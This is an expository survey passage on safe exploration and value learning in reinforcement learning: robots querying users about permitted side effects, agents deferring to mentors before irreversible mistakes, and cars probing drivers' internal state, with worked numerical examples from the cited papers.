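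Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid. Each trial placed ten carpets at random. The robot incurred no penalty for crossing a carpet and a random penalty between 0 and 1 for crossing any other cell. The left column and top row never had carpets, so a safe route always existed. Before moving, the robot asked one question, which could cover up to $k$ carpets. In every comparison, the algorithm found a query as good as the one found by exhaustive search of the relevant features, and its running time grew much more slowly with $k$. A greedy method adapted from recommender systems did nearly as well when $k$ was small but fell behind as $k$ grew. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When it could ask about nearly everything, even random questions worked well.

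The greedy method also does worse when the user may allow a door to be opened if the robot closes it afterwards. The robot then uses both of its questions on door d2, asking whether it is locked and whether it must be closed again. With the minimax-regret method, the robot asks about d2 and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one step.

A poor question may waste the user's attention, but it cannot make this robot less safe, because the linear program still rules out every change the user has not approved. A designer can therefore use rough approximations to choose the questions in a large house, as long as the final plan meets those constraints.

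### When the robot knows no safe route

If every route changes something the robot may not be allowed to change, the robot cannot start. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) try to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with the fewest expected questions. The robot now asks about one feature at a time, and it needs a probability that each feature is free to change.

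In one of their examples, there are two routes to the switch. One changes features A and B, and the other changes A and C. A is free with probability 0.5, and B and C with probability 0.6 each. An obvious approach is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about its most promising feature, which is B or C. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about A first takes

$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 1.7,$$

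because a refusal ends the matter at once, and after permission the robot asks about B and needs to ask about C only if B is locked.

Finding the best sequence exactly is too slow for large problems, so Zhang and colleagues score each feature by the progress it could make towards either conclusion. A blocking set is a minimal set of features that would close every route if all of them were locked. Here the blocking sets are {A} and {B, C}. The robot has a safe route once every blocking set contains a free feature, and it knows that there is none once every route contains a locked feature. A feature's score is

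$$p_F \times (\text{share of blocking sets that contain it}) + (1-p_F) \times (\text{share of routes that contain it}),$$

where $p_F$ is its probability of being free. A scores 0.75 and B and C score 0.5 each, so the robot correctly starts with A.

The score works poorly when A is free with probability 0.9 and B and C with probability 0.1 each. The robot still asks about A first and needs 2.71 questions on average. A more elaborate heuristic accounts for the likelihood that no safe route exists. With it, the robot asks about B and C first to try to rule out both routes, and needs 2.09 questions on average.

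On a 6 × 6 grid with five walls, Zhang and colleagues ran 200 trials each with 10, 12 and 14 carpets, and both heuristics came close to the optimal number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal choice took about 41 seconds per question. On a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, where computing the exact optimum was infeasible, the elaborate heuristic came closest to the performance of an oracle given the answers in advance.

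### Paying to see a reward

An agent can also learn what people want by acting and having someone score the result. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that receives a reward for each action but can see that reward only by accepting a deduction $c$ from its total. The deduction represents a person's effort or, in a clinical trial, an expensive medical test. The ideal agent asks to see the reward whenever the information is worth more than $c$.

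Calculating that value for one observation at a time is misleading. A single extra score rarely changes which action looks best, so each observation seems worthless and the agent stops paying too early. For the simple case of choosing repeatedly among several options, Krueger and colleagues estimate the number of observations $\hat m$ that the second-best option would need to catch up with the best. The agent pays if

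$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \times (\text{expected regret from committing now}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer sets.

Krueger and colleagues find that when actions lead from one state to another, an agent should not accept a penalty to observe rewards in states it cannot avoid. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so a score for that position cannot improve anyone's play. The researchers built a Y-shaped corridor in which only the rewards in the two states at the far end are worth the penalty for observing them. Over 4,096 episodes, agents that estimated the value of each reward separately did better there because they didn't observe rewards along the corridor. In a plain chain of states, they did worse than agents that used the same observation limit for every state, and when the penalty was high, an agent that never observed rewards did remarkably well. The researchers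 do not present these results as a rigorous evaluation.

In the example with A, B and C, both routes change feature A, so it is also unavoidable, yet it is the best feature to ask about. This is because Zhang and colleagues' robot can refuse the job, whereas Krueger and colleagues' agent has to pass through the corridor whatever it learns. Whether an unavoidable harm is worth asking about therefore depends on whether the designer lets the robot stop and report that it cannot do the task safely.

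The penalty for asking also doesn't include any harm the agent does by acting first. The agent can observe only the reward of the action it is taking, so it would have to walk on the carpet before it could ask whether anyone minded. Krueger and colleagues defend this restriction for cases where a person can see things missing from the agent's description of the world. They leave questions about past or hypothetical actions to later work.

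### Keeping options open until the user speaks

Turner and colleagues' model, described earlier, gives the agent no chance to ask. They call it a delayed-specification assistance game and compare the agent to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of likely orders.

They use the game to test an existing method called attainable utility preservation, which subtracts a penalty from the agent's ordinary reward $R_{\text{env}}$:

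$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R_{\text{env}}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could pursue goal $i$ after action $a$, and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is how well it could do so after doing nothing for a step. The experiment used $n = 20$ randomly generated goals. The penalty is small for opening a door that the agent can close again and can be large for an irreversible push, whereas "unknown means locked" forbids both.

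Turner and colleagues let each agent act for ten steps, then scored how well it could do on a goal it had not seen. In a world where the careless route permanently pushes a crate into a corner, the penalized agent beat an ordinary one on 780 of 1,000 random goals. In a world where the careless route bumps into a pacing human, it won on only 493, and the researchers are unsure why. The penalized agent also lost very little when the true goal was the reverse of what the designers had in mind. An agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner later if the user turns out to want that.

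### What permission takes for granted

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the features on the robot's list. They give the example of a user who worries that an open door will let the cat escape. If the list includes doors but not the cat, and the user doesn't think of the cat when allowing the robot to open d2, the robot will let the cat out without violating any lock, because it treats changes to unlisted features as allowed. The assistant with the box of papers could read them without moving or dirtying anything, so a robot with a list of physical features would consider reading them safe. Turner and colleagues' penalty would not reliably prevent the reading either, because the assistant can pursue other goals just as well afterward as before.

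Real products have caused harms of this kind. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and smeared them around the house, and another in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The paper notes that designers often discover such effects only after deployment. A better way of choosing questions about carpets and doors would not have helped either machine.

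Zhang and colleagues also assume that the user answers correctly. A mistaken refusal makes the robot take a detour, but the user could lose a vase after giving permission by mistake. This risk grows with the number of permissions a plan depends on. If each permission has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake, the route across the carpet carries a 5% risk of an unwanted change and the route that moves b1 and opens d2 carries nearly 10%, yet the linear program treats both routes as equally safe.

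Asking a question in this model only takes up the user's attention, which is represented by the limit on $k$ or the count of questions. Questions cannot change what the user minds, although in other settings they can. Waiting is also harmless, because the 2020 paper assumes that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. Without that assumption, if the switch controlled an overheating heater, the carpet could burn while the robot waited for an answer. The robot also knows what each of its actions will change, so it never has to ask which actions are dangerous.

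### Learning about side effects on the job

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) starts with a robot that does not know its actions have side effects. Told to push a box across a room, it pushes the box over a rug and dirties the rug. The robot collects feedback, trains a statistical model to predict the penalty for each action, and plans again. It puts its task first and avoids side effects only within a set limit on how much this may slow the task. This reverses the priorities of Zhang and colleagues' robot, so the paper restricts the method to harms that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

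They compare several kinds of feedback, and these differ in whether the robot has to cause the harm in order to learn about it:

| Feedback | How the robot learns | Does learning cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person states the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | No |
| Approval | A person approves or rejects randomly chosen actions | No |
| Demonstrations | The robot compares its plan with a person's way of doing the task | No |
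| Corrections | A person watches the robot carry out its plan and stops it when it does something unacceptable | Yes, unless the person stops it in time |
| Exploration | The robot tries actions and receives the penalties | Yes, outside a simulator |

In tests on 15 × 15 grids, with penalties of 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones, corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the harm after 500 samples. Demonstrations were less reliable because they don't cover situations the person never entered, and the robot assumes every departure from the person's behavior is harmful. The safest ways of learning therefore require more from the person or teach the robot less. Random queries, for example, require the person to put an exact penalty on an action picked at random, which few people could do.

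Exploration also reduced side effects after a moderate number of episodes. The robot explored in a simulator, so it damaged nothing while learning. But the simulator has to contain the penalty for dirtying the rug, so a designer must already have thought of that harm. In a real house, the robot could discover a harm nobody had anticipated, but only by causing it, and only if someone noticed and told it. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that real-world exploration can be unsafe and that a designer may specify the simulated penalties wrongly.

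None of this feedback makes up for a feature missing from the robot's description of the world. When the type of floor surface was removed, the robot could no longer connect the penalty with the rug, and every form of feedback became less effective.

Their alternative is for the person to learn instead of the robot. The robot shares sample routes from its plan, and the person changes the room, for instance by moving a vase or putting a protective sheet over the rug. In the box-pushing test, five or fewer sample routes were enough to choose a change that prevented the side effects. The robot never needs to know that the rug matters, but the person must predict the robot's path from a few samples and be able and willing to rearrange the room.

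## A learner that asks a mentor before irreversible mistakes

Zhang and colleagues' robot knew in advance what each of its actions would change. Without that knowledge, an agent can fail even in a world with only two buttons. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One button leads to a state with a reward of 1 in every round, the other leads to a state with a reward of 0, and the agent can't tell which is which. Both states are permanent, so the agent cannot try both buttons and keep the better one. Over $T$ rounds its regret is either 0 or about $T$, and no algorithm can improve those odds, because the agent learns nothing about the buttons before it presses one.

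Theories of trial-and-error learning usually guarantee sublinear regret, meaning that the average shortfall per round approaches zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways to get this guarantee when an environment might contain traps, which are states that permanently ruin the agent's prospects. One is to assume there are no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or compare the agent only with the best it could still have done. That comparison does not penalize an agent for a trap it has already entered. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

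### Why trying everything is fatal

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a result of this kind for a very weak standard of success called asymptotic optimality. An agent meets this standard if, in every environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Even an agent stuck in a trap can meet the standard, but the standard still requires agents to keep experimenting.

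Suppose an agent has walked up to a cliff edge 100 times and will never do so again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st visit. The agent would never get that reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, it must keep trying every action forever. If one of those actions has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and falls further with each additional attempt.

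Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They assume that the true world offers no way to earn near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. Even without this assumption, the result holds for the three asymptotically optimal agents they review. One of these is Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which explores more when it expects to learn more.

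This is an argument against demanding optimality in every possible environment. An agent can avoid the problem by weighing what it might learn against what it might lose. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 every round. A second action gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action in the first round raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is down to 1 in 103, and another attempt would reduce the expected value to below 0.46. The agent should then stop trying the second action, even though it will never find out whether stopping was right.

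An agent that stops experimenting stops learning, as the cautious controller did. Its remaining way to learn is to have someone else show it what to do.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a mentor. In each round the agent sees an input, such as a description of a patient or a stretch of road, and either acts or queries the mentor. A query hands over the round: the mentor shows what they would do, and that action takes effect. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ from action $y_t$ on input $x_t$ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize

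$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

which is its chance of getting through all $T$ rounds. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

Multiplying the payoffs sets a much stricter standard than adding them. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a nearly perfect average payoff, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 37% over 1,000 rounds and 0.005% over 10,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

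The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It also has no belief about what people want. The mentor's behavior stands in for human goals, and the agent needs some way to carry it over from one input to the next. The paper assumes what it calls local generalization,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

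where $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar case, its chance of avoiding catastrophe that round falls by at most $L$ times the distance between the two cases.

Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an algorithm queries the mentor approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

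The proof relies on many small hazards. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, a range divided into equal sections. One of two actions is right in each section, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent in any other section. As an invented example, suppose $L = 1$ and the agent has a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries. A wrong action adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent never queries in at least 9,000 sections, so it can only guess there. It will take about 450,000 wrong actions, which leaves a survival chance of about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

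### Acting in familiar states and asking in unfamiliar ones

The positive theorem limits the mentor's complexity by requiring the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. Policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer one. In the impossible world, the dimension equals the number of sections, which grows with $T$.

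If the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be spread out enough that an adversary cannot pick each one exactly. A finite Littlestone dimension is a stricter requirement, but it allows any sequence of inputs. These are the standard conditions under which an agent can learn when no mistake is catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn something without catastrophic risk, it can also learn it with that risk, as long as it can ask for help.

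A similar limit applies to assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows that when the human has fewer actions than possible preferences, and the environment can adapt to the players, regret in some games must grow in proportion to $T$. With two human actions, this regret is at least $T/6$. The paper's algorithms therefore assume that the environment does not react to the players.

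Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has two parts. The first is Hedge, a standard learning method that keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class. It queries the mentor at random with a small probability and reduces the weight of policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. It then draws a policy according to the weights and proposes that policy's action. The second part checks the proposal by finding the nearest input on which the agent has asked for help and seen the mentor take the proposed action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor again; otherwise it takes the proposed action.

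The check compares actions as well as inputs. If a car has often observed its mentor braking on icy bends but not accelerating, it still queries the mentor before accelerating on one.

The check also explains why the share of rounds with queries falls to zero as deployments get longer. When the agent asks about an unfamiliar input, the mentor may take the action the agent proposed. The check then no longer triggers a query for that action on inputs within the threshold distance, so a bounded range of inputs allows only a limited number of such queries. If the mentor takes a different action, Hedge was about to make a mistake, and it makes few of them. For longer deployments, the designer lowers both the threshold and the rate of random queries. A lower threshold means more inputs to ask about, but their number grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

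### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, a wrong action may cause a catastrophe but never leads the agent to different inputs from the mentor's. The agent also gets no reward for doing its job well. The paper ended with the question of whether an agent could earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions and no resets while needing less and less help. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues concludes that it can, under similar assumptions. In the 2025 model, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and each faces the consequences of its own actions, so an agent that presses the wrong button while its mentor presses the right one has a regret of $T-1$.

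The proof chains three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. For illustration, we take $T$ to be 100 million, let the inputs vary along a single dimension, and ignore constants and logarithms.

1. Start with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every round and makes only a handful of mistakes. If it instead queries at random in a million of the 100 million rounds, it learns from one round in 100 and makes about 100 mistakes.
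2. Add the familiarity check with a threshold of 1/10,000. Each mistake now adds at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, so 100 mistakes add 1%.
3. Keep the algorithm as it is, and treat ending up in worse states than the mentor as the catastrophe. A 1% chance of losing up to 100 million in reward comes to a million.

The third step works because the agent never sees rewards or payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on them. The guarantee from the second step therefore holds for every allowed payoff function at once, including the one used in the third step.

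The agent in this example asks for help in about 1% of rounds and loses about 1% of the reward. Both shares fall as $T$ grows, but much more slowly when the inputs have more dimensions. Regret and queries both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, the agent would need $10^{44}$ rounds to bring either share to 1%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could improve the bounds significantly.

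### Other rules for when to ask

Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action in every state, but can otherwise perform badly. In an environment without traps, even an advisor who acts at random meets these conditions.

The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It draws one hypothesis and finds the best action under it. It delegates the decision to the advisor if, under at least one hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor would never take that action. Suppose there are two buttons, and the agent has to press the good one in every round. It has one hypothesis for each button being the good one. Under each hypothesis, the advisor would never press the bad button, so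 the agent delegates at first. It sees which button the advisor presses, discards the hypothesis that the other button is good, and needs no more help.

For a planning horizon of 100 million rounds, Kosoy's bounds give a regret of about a million but only about 100 delegations, again ignoring constants. The constants matter because both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. The bounds also require the true world to be among those hypotheses.

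Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper also proposes an agent, called Mentee, that leaves all exploration to its mentor. The more information it expects to gain by watching, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps and collected more reward than both its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Exploring for information is safer here because the agent does it only by watching a mentor who avoids traps.

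*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is itself cautious. The agent considers its most probable models of the world, taking just enough of them to cover a fixed share of its belief, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose the usual route is worth 0.5 in every model. An untested shortcut is worth 0.8 in a model with 90% of the belief and 0 in two others with 6% and 4%. The shortcut is worth 0.72 on average, so an ordinary agent takes it. If the pessimistic agent's models must cover 95% of its belief, it has to include the 6% model, where the shortcut is worth 0, so it keeps to the usual route. At 85% it would consider only the first model and take the shortcut.

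To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the pessimistic agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the example, it might draw the first model and a mentor who takes the shortcut, which gives a difference of 0.3. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15%. It always defers if its own worst-case value is zero.

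| Agent | What it assumes about the mentor | When it asks | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The policy belongs to a known, learnable class | It has seen no similar case in which the mentor took the proposed action (and sometimes at random) | Nearly the mentor's reward |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | The advisor might never take the proposed action | Nearly the best possible reward |
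| Cohen and colleagues, Mentee | The policy is one the agent considers possible | It expects to learn a lot by watching | Eventually at least the value of the mentor's policy |
| Cohen and Hutter | The policy is one the agent considers possible | The mentor might do better than its own worst case | The same, and it probably never causes an unprecedented event |

The agents in the first two rows ask because an action they are considering may be dangerous. The pessimistic agent rejects such actions on its own and asks mostly because it may be missing an opportunity. In the long run, if it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers could not have described that event in advance. But the mentor may cause such an event, and the guarantee then no longer covers events of that kind. Computing the agent's beliefs exactly is also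 infeasible in general.

### What the mentor has to supply

With all of these methods, the mentor takes the risk of trying something for the first time. If nobody has ever pressed either button, the mentor can only guess. The theorems limit how much risk the agent adds, but they do not make that guess any safer. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million rounds without one, and an agent with no regret would do just as badly. Plaut and colleagues accept this in the 2024 paper, arguing that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

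Cohen and colleagues have the mentor act instead of approving the agent's plans because a person might never stumble into a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognize the danger when a machine proposes it. The household robot's permission queries and the off switch have the same weakness as plan approval. If the mentor can recognize risky actions, however, Cohen and colleagues think blocking them is better, since it interferes less with the agent.

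A mentor may also be wrong, but in the familiarity method, the agent always takes the mentor's action when it asks about an unfamiliar case. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats paying for an expert's answer and following it as separate choices, and lets the learner correct answers. Its regret bound includes a term for what the learner loses while learning how to respond, and in a world with traps, a single such loss could be catastrophic.

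The familiarity rule also works only if similar cases are similarly dangerous. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of distance that placed the two spots far apart. A box of junk mail and a box of tax records may look identical to the assistant deciding what to shred. If it has seen its owner shred the first, it will treat the second as familiar and shred it without asking. The theorems assume that the agent measures these distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

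In the familiarity method, asking the mentor does not add to the agent's regret. Plaut and colleagues count queries separately because they see no clear way to weigh them against regret. They also assume that the mentor answers within the round and behaves the same however often the agent asks. But a driver who has to take over from a self-driving car on an icy bend may need several seconds to respond, and may be out of practice if the car rarely asks.

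### With nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. In each round, it either follows this policy and gets a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, or abstains and gets 0. Abstaining is always safe, but the agent learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted.

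The method assumes that the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from familiar conditions, so acting at distance $d$ cannot lose more than $Ld$. The agent can therefore experiment close to what it knows without losing much. It acts only within a trusted region, which is larger for longer deployments, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence already shows harm. Liaw and Plaut prove that this gives sublinear regret when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, although the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

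This kind of caution fails if every input is far from familiar conditions. Suppose every input is at distance $T$ from them, and acting might either give a reward of 1 in every round or lose about $LT$ the first time. A single experiment could then lose as much as all $T$ rounds could gain, up to the factor $L$, so Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent must abstain every time. If acting would have given a reward of 1 in every round, the agent gives up the full $T$ and never learns that acting was safe.

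## A robot car that tests drivers by nudging into their lane

The agents in the previous section could ask a mentor or safely do nothing. A car on a highway cannot question the driver in the next lane, and it often cannot safely wait, because it may have only seconds to decide whether to merge. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) designed a car that learns about the other driver by edging towards their lane and watching how they react. Most earlier methods for estimating people's goals or habits learned passively, from whatever people happened to do.

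The hidden state in the experiments is whether the driver is attentive or distracted, but the method also applies to goals and preferences. The researchers expect that a robot using it to help someone with a task could commit to one possible goal to see whether the person objects.

### Choosing a move that separates two kinds of driver

The car needs a model of each kind of driver. Sadigh and colleagues recorded people driving in a simulator and inferred a reward function from the recordings, with terms for staying in lane, keeping up speed and avoiding other cars. To model a distracted driver, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions. For each move the car might make, it predicts the best response under both reward functions, as if the driver knew the move in advance. It treats responses with lower reward as exponentially less likely, and updates its belief about the hidden state $\phi$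 by

$$b_{t+1}(\phi) \propto b_t(\phi)\cdot P(u_H \mid x_t, u_R, \phi),$$

where $u_H$ is what the driver does, $u_R$ is what the car does, and $x_t$ describes the cars' positions and speeds. This is the household assistant's update with the agent's own action added. By changing $u_R$, the car can look for a situation in which the two kinds of driver would behave differently.

Suppose the car starts with a 10% belief that the driver is distracted (all figures here are invented). If the car stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers both carry on as before, so it learns nothing. If it nudges into the driver's lane, an attentive driver slows down 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. If the driver doesn't slow down, the car's belief that the driver is distracted rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If the driver does slow down, it falls to about 2%.

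The researchers measure uncertainty by entropy, $H(b) = -\sum_\phi b(\phi)\log b(\phi)$. In this example, nudging reduces it by 0.16 bits on average. An ideal planner would work out how much that reduction improves the rest of the trip, but the full calculation is intractable. Sadigh and colleagues instead reward the reduction itself and add the car's ordinary reward for driving:

$$r_R = \big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big] + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}(x_t, u_R, u_H, b_t).$$

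The car plans a short sequence of moves with the highest expected total, makes the first move, observes the driver and plans again. The first term in that total is information gain, which counts even if it would not change what the car does next. The second term is partly a safety measure, so that the car keeps avoiding collisions while it tests the driver. The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ by experiment.

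### Three tests

Nobody programmed the car to nudge or brake. The planner arrived at these moves because the two driver models respond to them differently.

| Test | Attentive driver | Distracted driver | What the car did with distracted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging into the next lane on a highway | Slows down, or speeds up to get clear | Holds speed and gets closer | Moved back to its own lane |
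| Braking in front of the driver | Slows down | Struggles to keep a safe distance | Braked less |
| Inching into an intersection | Slows down | Keeps going | Stopped, and even backed up |

Sadigh and colleagues compared this car with a passive one that updated its beliefs in the same way but planned only to avoid collisions. In simulation, the probing car had a more accurate belief about the driver's attentiveness in every case, while the passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones or the reverse. The test was easy because the simulated drivers followed the car's own model exactly.

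The researchers then recruited eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26 to drive in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove with both cars, once while paying attention and once while playing a game on a phone, in an order that varied between people. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were closer to the truth than the passive car's for both groups, and the researchers report $p < 0.0001$ for every comparison. But the analysis uses many readings from the same eight people, so it is weak evidence of how much other drivers' reactions would vary. The drivers also knew they could not get hurt.

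In a longer journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that active probing also made the car more efficient. They extend the method from driving style to drivers' intentions.

### Probing to influence drivers, and probing crowds

A car can also use what it learns to change what the driver does. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes simulations in which an autonomous car drives in front of someone who would like to go faster. If the car only watches, it never discovers this, because the driver can't go faster than the car in front. The probing car alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of choosing moves that would most change its current belief. After 50 seconds, its best estimate of the driver's preferred speed was 23.6 meters per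 second, against a true value of 25. The passive car's estimate was 19.9, close to the 20 at which both cars had started.

Wang and colleagues set a cutoff of 23 meters per second, above which the car slows down and blocks the driver, who then changes lanes. They argue that signaling would not achieve this because many drivers stay in their lane unless something is in the way. The blocking is meant to make traffic more efficient and give the driver a better trip, but the driver has no way of knowing that.

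*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends probing from one driver to a crowd of pedestrians. The robot moves among them and estimates three personality traits (psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism) from how each person avoids others. Its cost function has separate terms for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and gaining information. The information term adds up the expected gain for everyone within range, so the robot tends to approach the people it knows least about.

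In simulation, probing reduced the error in personality estimates by 29.2% and the remaining uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with passive observation. Probing helped most when few people were around, so the robot is most intrusive towards people who are alone. When a single person was walking around a ring-shaped space, the probing robot recorded 2,029 close encounters and the passive robot 82, and the probing robot's error was about half as large. In a crowd of 100, people came close to the robot anyway, and probing reduced the error only from 2.13 to 1.85. Probing was likewise of little use to Bar-Shalom and Tse's controllers when they would learn without it.

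### Steering people to critical decision points

When several goals begin with the same actions, a robot may do better to wait for the moment when they diverge. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such moments critical decision points. They score a state $s$, given the history $h$ of what has happened so far, by how much the possible goals disagree about the person's next action:

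$$M(s,h) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s,h),\ \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s,h)\big).$$

The distribution $\bar\pi_{g}$ gives the probability of each next action for a person with goal $g$, averaged over the ways of pursuing that goal, and $D$ measures how much two such distributions differ. A state is critical if $M$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose a person and a robot have gathered most of the ingredients that a salad and a stew have in common. If the robot puts them in a pan, it is guessing that the person is making stew. If it fetches the remaining shared ingredients instead, its work is useful for either dish, and it leaves the person no noncommittal actions to take. The person then has to put the kale in either the pan or the bowl, which shows the robot what they are cooking.

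Ghose and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, where the person and the robot took turns and a meal took 18.7 steps on average. Their method added 0.70 unnecessary steps, compared with 7.02 for an information-gain method adapted from Sadigh and colleagues and 11.0 for a Bayesian method that acted on its best guess about the recipe. The new method's first correct prediction of the recipe typically came within the first third of the interaction, and its last wrong one came around the midpoint.

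Like Sadigh and colleagues' car, the information-gain robot had a task term, but this term rewarded actions that suited the recipe the robot currently rated most likely, so a wrong guess wasted work. In a trial with a physical robot and a researcher as the cook, it fetched an onion for a kale and tomato smoothie and took seven extra steps. The task term in Ghose and colleagues' robot rewards actions that fit many recipes, a form of option-preserving behavior. That robot began with yogurt and water, which many recipes use, and took one extra step.

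Critical decision points cannot explain the whole improvement. A version that looked for them without considering earlier actions did worse than information gain, adding 9.46 steps. Performance also fell when the researchers removed either the term for keeping to generally useful actions or the term for learning.

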